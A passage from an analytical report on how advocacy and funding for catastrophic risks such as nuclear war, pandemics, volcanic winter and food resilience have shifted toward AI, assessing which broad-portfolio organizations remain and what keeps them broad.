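| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Stockpiles of food and medicine, plans to keep government working |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Expand existing measures |
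| Pandemic | Natural outbreaks will become more common; little evidence on engineered ones | Faster development of medical treatments, better communication |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Evacuations, replacement resources for survivors |

Willis and colleagues judged that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activity. They expected the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay level or fall. The summary gives no combined figure for all the hazards, though the Act had called for expert estimates of one. A sum would have meant little, because volcanic eruptions have a known average rate (equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 500 over 30 years), while estimates for nuclear war differ widely.

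They recommended more federal research, more international cooperation, and comprehensive risk assessment as a normal part of government. They also said governments should make plans when an assessment is supported by adequate evidence. This favours planning for hazards such as volcanoes, nuclear war and natural pandemics. For AI, where they found little evidence, it favours doing more research first and making plans that can cope with uncertainty.

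### What officials did next

The department was badly placed to act on the report. OECD's *Country case study*, based on interviews with American officials in September and October 2024, found no office responsible for assessing risk across all of homeland security and no reliable way to turn an assessment into a budget. The case study covers the department's planning at length but doesn't mention the 2022 Act. One official described an earlier pilot with RAND that took three or four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks.

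The same official said that a risk can lead to many kinds of action once leaders focus on it. The OECD gave the example of AI, on which the White House issued an executive order in 2023 that assigned specific tasks to the secretary and other agency heads. A report on six hazards, most of them unlikely in any given year, had no such sponsor.

By February 2026 the department's wider risk work had stalled. It told the GAO, Congress's audit office, that it had paused its response to a recommendation about its four-yearly homeland security review, which includes risk assessments, while it decided which part of the organization should be responsible. The review is separate from the department's duties under the 2022 Act but would draw on many of the same skills.

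In May 2026 a council reviewing FEMA proposed that state and local governments lead the response to disasters, with the federal government supporting them, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). The council also wanted standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, which could help. But its main proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Act, which requires planners to assume that the states can barely function. The Congressional Research Service noted that the council wanted its changes phased in over two to three years and that many would probably need legislation. It is unclear whether officials have written the annex on basic needs or held the exercise.

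Reorganizations and weak authority explain the slow progress well enough, so AI doesn't appear to have displaced this work. AI may have taken some of senior officials' attention, but so did wars, cyberattacks and arguments over FEMA's future.

### Extreme hazards at the United Nations

Work across hazards also continued at the United Nations. In May 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council had commissioned. The review was meant to inform a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. The two bodies had already published that note in 2023 with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. It extended their earlier work on defining hazards and called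 for a better understanding of extreme scenarios.

Definitions matter because disaster agencies often plan from lists of hazards. An official who wants to prepare for the loss of a year's sunlight will find it easier if the UN has named that hazard. But a review doesn't oblige governments to act or give them any money.

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed to about 65% of the publications on these risks that Sundaram and Mani found, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to the subject. This imbalance is a particular problem for food, because exporters such as Argentina and Australia might have to feed other countries if northern harvests failed. ALLFED has worked with officials in both countries.

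### Does resilience return under the heading of AI?

If AI makes wars, pandemics and cyberattacks more likely, preparing for those disasters is also a defence against AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early version of this argument. It noted that most existing approaches try to control how companies develop and release AI systems, and proposed ways for society to adapt as well. Advocates could use the argument to replace some of their lost funding with money from AI donors.

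The strongest recent support for resilience work comes from sceptics of fast AI takeover scenarios. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organization, on 10 November. They favour many defences against AI risks, of which alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They also think people and institutions change more slowly than AI improves. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fields where safety matters adopt AI decades after its invention. They cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases in use. If they are right, society has time to build defences that take ten years, but much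 of that work would come too late to help with the first dangers if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

Kapoor and colleagues use "resilience" to mean more than emergency food, including reform of the institutions that organize knowledge, work and government. STABL will produce research and is not a donor, so it can support ALLFED's argument but won't fund its work.

ALLFED had linked its work to AI in both its appeals. In the first, Denkenberger wrote that AI might heighten nuclear tensions, make engineered pandemics easier, and help attackers cut off electricity. In the November appeal, ALLFED joined other researchers in calling for a "multilayered defense against AI risk", with rapid response and backup plans for critical infrastructure. It also listed costs for projects that lacked funding. The last column of this table shows the AI-related disaster that each project would help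 with most directly.

| Project | Price | AI-related disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to keep vital services running in an extreme pandemic | $80,000 | A pathogen designed with AI |
| EU policy on critical infrastructure | $60,000–80,000 | An AI-enabled cyberattack |
| Emergency power and transport from modified cars | $30,000 | An AI-enabled cyberattack |
| Food resilience strategy for Australia | $90,000–130,000 | A nuclear war made likelier by AI |
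| Growing crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter | $100,000 | A nuclear war made likelier by AI |
| Trial of crops and new farmland for nuclear winter | $200,000–600,000 | A nuclear war made likelier by AI |

Pandemic and infrastructure projects serve both purposes well, and Coefficient Giving and the Hewlett Foundation have already offered money for similar work. To that extent, funding for resilience is returning under an AI label, although these donors have chosen to support only certain kinds.

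Backup food production does not fit well under the AI label. For AI to create a need for it, AI would have to contribute to a nuclear crisis, the crisis would have to become a war, and the war would have to produce enough smoke to ruin harvests. Suppose AI accounts for a fifth of the risk of nuclear war. A donor who counts only protection from AI will credit a crop trial with a fifth of its benefit in a nuclear winter, so the trial will look five times as expensive for the same benefit as it does to someone who cares about every cause of war. That donor would also give the trial no credit for its value after a volcanic eruption.

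RAND's assessment called response and recovery "not applicable" to AI, yet it listed AI's ability to amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the technology's most significant consequences. An analyst who counts those effects as AI risks could list food stockpiles in the table's AI row as well as its nuclear row. But even then, few donors would choose stockpiles over work to stop AI from causing a war.

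Crop trials and food plans therefore still need donors who care about nuclear war or about catastrophe in general. Longview Philanthropy, whose nuclear fund is open to such proposals, funded an ALLFED project on American policy in 2025, and Founders Pledge's experimental portfolio could also help. Preparation for a volcanic winter is in the weakest position because donors focused on AI or arms control have no reason to fund it. It happens mainly because the same crops would grow after a nuclear war.

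## Which broad-portfolio advocates remain

Crop trials and the organizations that press governments to prepare for catastrophe still need donors who worry about catastrophe in general. Several of these organizations have kept broad names and mission statements, but a better test of breadth is whether each has staff, recent policy output and money in 2026 for at least two hazards besides AI, or for all-hazards measures.

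The table shows the results of this test for eight candidates. Three of them, Global Shield, Good Ancestors and GCRI, were on the forum commenter's list of groups that had shrunk or moved almost entirely to AI. "Unclear" means the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail.

| Organization | Staff for other hazards | Recent output on other hazards | Money that could pay for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
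| Global Shield | A named contact for its NATO work | Resilience spending by NATO members | Grants for catastrophic-risk policy | Passes |
| Centre for Future Generations | Biotechnology and climate intervention teams | EU biotechnology law, technologies to cool the planet | €7.3 million budget in 2025 | Passes |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Biosecurity unit, risk management uncertain | Mainly biosecurity | General support until 2027 | Borderline |
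| Federation of American Scientists | Global Risk team | Mainly nuclear weapons | Several foundations | Borderline |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Outside authors | Report on five risks | The foundation's own money | Borderline |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Very small team | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Simon Institute | Unclear | UN briefing note of 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Good Ancestors | Unclear | DNA screening, in evidence on AI | Unclear | Fails |

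ALLFED would count as a broad-portfolio advocate on a literal reading, because backup food helps after several kinds of disaster. But it works on only one remedy and does not advise governments on extreme risks in general.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre had changed its focus areas before ChatGPT was released. Older versions of its EA Forum entry, whose revision history includes an edit by Magaway (2023), list AI, biosecurity and climate change. By the time Founders Pledge profiled the Centre in 2023, risk management had replaced climate change. This arguably broadened the programme, since better risk assessment helps with every hazard.

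But very few people did that work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a team of eleven in May 2024, two more than in the Founders Pledge profile. Three people worked on AI policy, two on biosecurity and one, James Ginns, on risk management. The other five led or ran the organization. The Centre's claim to cover all hazards therefore depended largely on Ginns, and the Centre could have lost that claim if he had resigned.

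That spring the risk management unit published an article in the New Statesman and a letter in the Financial Times. It also briefed the Labour Party, which won the general election a few weeks later, on a "three lines" system for managing risk, in which departments manage their own risks, a central team sets standards and checks that departments follow them, and independent auditors examine both. Some of the unit's work already concerned AI. In its summary of the period, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience listed one paper, on how AI developers should manage risk, under both AI and risk management.

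The biosecurity unit was moving in the same direction. In June 2023 its staff and several outside experts welcomed the government's promise of clearer leadership and accountability (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*). By October the unit was studying AI and biological weapons. Nelson and Rose warned in *Report launch* that without careful analysis people might overstate the threat or overlook it. The unit's two main publications in spring 2024 were about AI tools for biology.

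Staff are also hard to count by hazard because the subjects overlap. One of the Centre's staff, a Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow, advises on a wide range of topics in both subjects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience posted 19 job notices on its news page between April 2025 and October 2026, some of them for short contracts.

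| Subject of the job | Notices |
|---|---|
| AI | 5 |
| Biosecurity | 4 |
| AI or biosecurity, or both | 2 |
| Management, fundraising and communications | 8 |
| Risk management | 0 |

The Centre treated biosecurity as a serious subject. In December 2025 it offered £90,000 to £100,000 for an associate or deputy director of biosecurity policy, close to the "£100k+" it had offered a director of AI policy in July 2025. In July 2026 it sought a manager for a biosecurity fellowship. The fellowship could help replace some of the expertise that critics of 80,000 Hours feared the field would lose.

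The absence of risk management jobs is weaker evidence, because organizations do not advertise posts they have already filled. But when the Centre invited contractors to apply in July 2026, it said they would work across its "biosecurity and AI policy units" and mentioned no other unit.

On 10 March 2026 the Centre advertised for an editor and described itself as a think tank working on resilience to "extreme risk". Two days later it advertised for someone to write grant proposals and changed the phrase to "extreme AI and biological risk". The new wording is more likely to reflect the job than a change of mission, because the second job involved describing the Centre to donors, many of whom have programmes for AI and biosecurity but none for extreme risks in general.

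The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on only some extreme risks. Its website lists nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts as examples of risks "outside our current focus". The examples within its focus are pandemics and three dangers from AI: handing over important decisions to it, threats to democracy, and major accidents in infrastructure. The pandemics may be "natural or AI-engineered", so the Centre has not made biosecurity merely a part of AI policy.

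The Centre has also applied emergency planning methods to AI. In September 2025 it published a report on how prepared Britain was for AI security incidents, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, according to Whittaker's law firm summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. TIME reported that the Centre wanted officials to have emergency powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to AI models. Someone who had spent years on national resilience would be well qualified to design these powers, but the powers would not help people facing a failed harvest.

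In July 2026 the Centre responded to the government's new defence investment plan, discussing threats from AI first. That month it also advertised for an engineer under the heading "Technical AI safety". The engineer would report to Tommy Shaffer Shane, who was one of the Centre's three AI policy staff in 2024 and now leads its work on loss of control over AI.

The Centre's funding would allow it a broader focus than this. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) records a grant of £4 million over three years for general support. The foundation listed the grant under both AI and biosecurity, but the listing only shows which programmes the foundation thinks the grant serves and doesn't restrict how the Centre spends it. The Centre could use the money to hire three experts in national risk assessment.

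The foundation also promised to match other donations to the Centre, up to £3 million, and did not limit the match to gifts for AI work. If the Centre raised the full £3 million, it would have £10 million over three years, or about £3.3 million a year, with 70% coming from the foundation. To reduce that share to half, the Centre would have to raise £7 million elsewhere.

The Centre is therefore a borderline case. It works on only one hazard besides AI, so it counts as a broad-portfolio advocate only if it still does substantial work on how governments manage risk in general. One or two specialists would be enough for that work, and the Centre can afford to employ them.

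### Global Shield and NATO's resilience money

Global Shield presses governments to adopt policies that reduce global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it, worth $2.32 million over two years, for work that would start in the United States and Australia. Open Philanthropy listed the grants under AI and biosecurity, as it had the Centre's grant.

Global Shield also appears in Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, but the stated purpose of its two grants covers all catastrophic risks. The foundation had no programme for catastrophic risk policy in general, so it had to file even the broadest advocacy under a particular hazard.

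Some of Global Shield's work in the United States applied to all hazards. According to Founders Pledge, Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of the plans that keep the federal government running in an emergency, such as a pandemic, a nuclear attack or a long power failure. Founders Pledge considers the existing plans outdated.

In Europe, Global Shield found much more spending to influence. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 5% of their national income on defence by 2035. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, this comprises 3.5% of national income for core military spending and 1.5% for related purposes, including civil preparedness and resilience. A country with a national income of €1 trillion would have to spend €15 billion a year on the second category.

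The foundation called the rules on what counts towards the 1.5% "opaque" and expected them to become clearer in 2026, which gave advocates a specific issue to work on. Under loose rules, a government could report a large increase in resilience spending by relabelling roads and cables it already planned to pay for, without adding any protection. Strict rules could direct the money to backup generators, water supplies and hospital stocks, which would help in almost any disaster. Senior national officials met at NATO headquarters on 28 April to discuss progress on these investments (NATO, 2026).

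In July 2026 the European associations for electricity, water, telecommunications and hospitals issued a joint appeal. Eurelectric's *Joint Policy Statement European Critical Infrastructure Associations* (2026) offers NATO and its members the associations' help in making sure the money delivers "meaningful new resilience capabilities". It lists Jobe Solomon of Global Shield as the contact for inquiries, which suggests that Global Shield organized the appeal or had a large part in it.

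The associations have an interest in the outcome because their members would receive some of the money. This helps advocates, since power companies and hospitals will still want public money for resilience after donors lose interest. ALLFED had no industry behind it. The coalition has no food or farming association, so backup food supply could again be left out.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar case for investing in resilience under Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to maintain their own capacity to resist attack. It cites migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and includes AI among several technologies that make it easier for small groups to cause catastrophic harm. The commentary might be too general for a donor focused on AI, but it wouldn't be for a defence minister who has to justify spending 1.5% of national income.

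Global Shield had a live all-hazards campaign in the summer of 2026, so the forum commenter's claim that it had to move almost entirely to AI does not fit this record well. But one campaign and one named staff member do not show how the organization divides its time, and most of its people could be working on AI. It is unclear whether the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a similar campaign at that time.

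The campaign could also achieve a lot for its cost. Global Shield's two grants came to $1.16 million a year. If its work led the country in the example to spend even a thousandth of its €15 billion on useful measures it would otherwise have neglected, the gain would be €15 million a year, more than ten times the grants. It would be hard to prove that Global Shield caused such a change, because NATO staff, defence companies and the infrastructure associations are also trying to influence the same rules.

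### Good Ancestors

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity with a very broad mission. In *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the country's cyber security strategy, it said it was dedicated to improving the long-term future of humanity. In the submission's full title, it called the strategy a chance to acknowledge and address the risks of AI. By April 2026 the charity was introducing itself to officials as one that makes policy recommendations for Australia's biggest challenges and helps organize a campaign called Australians for AI Safety. According to the campaign, the charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, has also been its spokesperson.

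In its submissions on critical infrastructure, the charity applies this mission to AI. Australian law requires the owners of power stations, ports and similar assets to plan for many kinds of hazard, including natural disasters. A general advocate could use a review of these rules to ask about solar storms or a severe pandemic. Good Ancestors asked for changes that deal with AI in *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence*, and proposed bringing AI infrastructure under the same law in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*. When the government wanted stronger powers to direct infrastructure owners, Good Ancestors (2026) supported it and concentrated on the two measures most relevant to AI.

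The small charity Good Ancestors had urged a Senate inquiry to support an AI safety institute, and by January 2026 Australia was about to open one. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that the charity had polled 139 people working on AI safety and policy. They welcomed the institute but feared that bureaucracy would deter the best candidates.

The clearest exception is biosecurity. In its evidence to the same inquiry, Good Ancestors explained how Australia could change its import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Screening would be worth doing even without AI, but the inquiry was about AI, and the charity presented screening as one of several responses to it. In a letter to the agriculture minister on 4 May 2026, released that August by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), others also called for action on synthetic DNA because AI had made the knowledge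 needed for a biological weapon easier to obtain.

Good Ancestors therefore doesn't qualify as a broad-portfolio advocate, since it raised even its one other hazard with Parliament in the context of AI. The forum commenter was right that the charity now focuses on AI, but probably wrong that it was forced to move there. The charity says it has been deeply engaged in AI policy "since our creation", so it may have had little broad work to give up.

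### Brussels and Geneva

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is the largest of the surviving broad organizations whose staff numbers are known, with the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025. *Annual Report 2025* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) describes its programmes on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain) and climate interventions. The AI team promoted a European research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The biotechnology team asked for biosecurity safeguards in a planned EU law, and the climate team began a project with the University of Leeds and the OECD on who should govern attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The think tank counts as a broad organization because biotechnology and climate interventions could both cause serious harm worldwide. It is doubtful whether neurotechnology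 belongs with them, because the main concerns there are privacy, mental health and manipulation. The think tank also chooses its subjects by technology and has no programme on nuclear war, natural pandemics or volcanoes, so it covers several hazards but does not prepare governments for catastrophe in general.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works in Geneva, close to the UN's disaster agency. It contributed to the 2023 UN briefing note, which was all-hazards work that few other groups were doing. But the note is three years old and doesn't show what the institute does now. UN work on AI has grown a great deal since then, so the institute's staff may have moved to AI to meet the demand, as others did.

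### Foundations and older institutes

The Global Challenges Foundation, which helps fund the nuclear consortium, has kept a broader focus than most advocates. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) cover five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. They consider only the military use of AI, and they all call for better global governance. The foundation relies on outside experts for this work, so it is more a patron of broad advocacy than an advocate with its own policy teams.

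The Global Risk team at the Federation of American Scientists covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroids. Its nuclear work does not depend on AI. In 2025 the federation planned a training course, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, for people who study nuclear arsenals from public sources. Its recent work on biological risk, however, was part of the project on AI that ended in May 2026. The federation would count as a broad-portfolio advocate if it also had a biosecurity programme that did not depend on AI.

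GCRI was in a weaker position. It finished 2024 with its "smallest team ever", according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Its co-founder Tony Barrett had just left for the Department of Homeland Security, which had to carry out the 2022 Act. He joined a centre for managing national risk within the department's cyber security agency. His move may have helped the government, but it left the institute with one fewer person to cover the subjects its director still listed: nuclear tensions, bird flu, climate change and AI.

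The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and AI, and its website has more than 500,000 readers a month, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It does not belong in the table because it is a media outlet. A magazine can cover a new hazard by commissioning an article, but an advocate usually has to hire someone who will spend years getting to know the officials responsible.

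### What keeps a portfolio broad

General support grants, several donors, a broad founding mission, and a government client that has to manage every risk could each help an organization keep working on several hazards. A client here means officials who regularly use the organization's advice, whether or not they pay for it. The table shows which of these factors apply to the two organizations that pass and to the most important borderline case.

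| Organization | General support | Several donors | Client that manages all risks | Broad founding mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Shield | Partly, for catastrophic-risk policy | Unclear | Partly, through NATO members | Yes |
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes, from early donors | Still seeking them | No, mostly officials with one subject | Yes, for new technologies |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Yes | Yes, but one is dominant | Yes, the Cabinet Office | Yes, but it has set some risks aside |

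A broad mission seems to offer the least protection against a shift to AI. Good Ancestors has one and works almost entirely on AI, and the Legal Priorities Project began with a mission broad enough to cover all of law. A founding mission can rule out work outside it, but AI fits almost any mission that mentions the future or catastrophe. To have much effect, the mission would have to name the other hazards or reserve staff for them.

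General support has a stronger effect because it removes the pressure that ORCG faced when donors paid only for AI. But the director still decides what to work on, so general support does little to keep an organization broad once its leaders have changed their minds. Open Philanthropy gave the Legal Priorities Project general support within weeks of the group's announcement that it would turn to AI, and the group went ahead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has had far more unrestricted money and still seems to have concentrated on AI and biosecurity.

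Having several donors helps an organisation keep a broad portfolio only if those donors want to fund different things. Adding donors can even narrow a portfolio, and this may happen to the Centre for Future Generations. In 2025 it spent €7.28 million and had an income of €5.58 million. It took the remaining €1.7 million, or 23% of its spending, from reserves that its early donors had provided. It now hopes to replace those reserves with money from more foundations, research agencies and public institutions.

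New donors to the Centre for Future Generations may prefer to fund a particular programme, as the British government's research agency ARIA already does with the think tank's project on reflecting sunlight. If other donors offer money only for AI, the AI team can grow while the neurotechnology team depends on what is left. Nearly half of the think tank's spending goes on core costs, such as management, communications and its office, which restricted grants often cover poorly. Its plan to stay at its present size for now may help by reducing the pressure to accept whatever money is easiest to raise.

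A government client may give broad-portfolio advocates the most lasting protection, because officials responsible for all risks cannot drop one when it goes out of fashion. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a national assessment of the most serious risks, and the government says it plans for every risk in that assessment, with a department responsible for each. Those departments will still need advice on volcanic ash and power failures when ministers are mainly interested in AI. The American system described earlier had no office responsible for all risks, so general advocates there had less chance of finding such a client.

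Officials' demand for free advice does not keep the adviser funded. Donors paid for the staff time that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience used to write its six commentaries for the Cabinet Office in 2024. A donor focused on AI would have little reason to pay for the next six unless some of them concerned AI.

Global Shield is in the opposite position. It has looser formal ties to government, but the NATO commitment runs until 2035 and covers civil preparedness whatever the cause of the emergency. Infrastructure companies also have their own money and reasons to lobby for civil preparedness. If Global Shield can persuade some of them to share the cost of its campaign, it will depend less on catastrophic-risk donors, but it will have to show that it isn't just working for the companies.

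The Centre for Long-Term Resilience will face a decision sooner, because its three-year grant ends around August 2027. Coefficient Giving could renew the grant as general support or replace it with separate grants for AI and biosecurity. Separate grants might well be larger, but nobody would then be paying for a risk management specialist.
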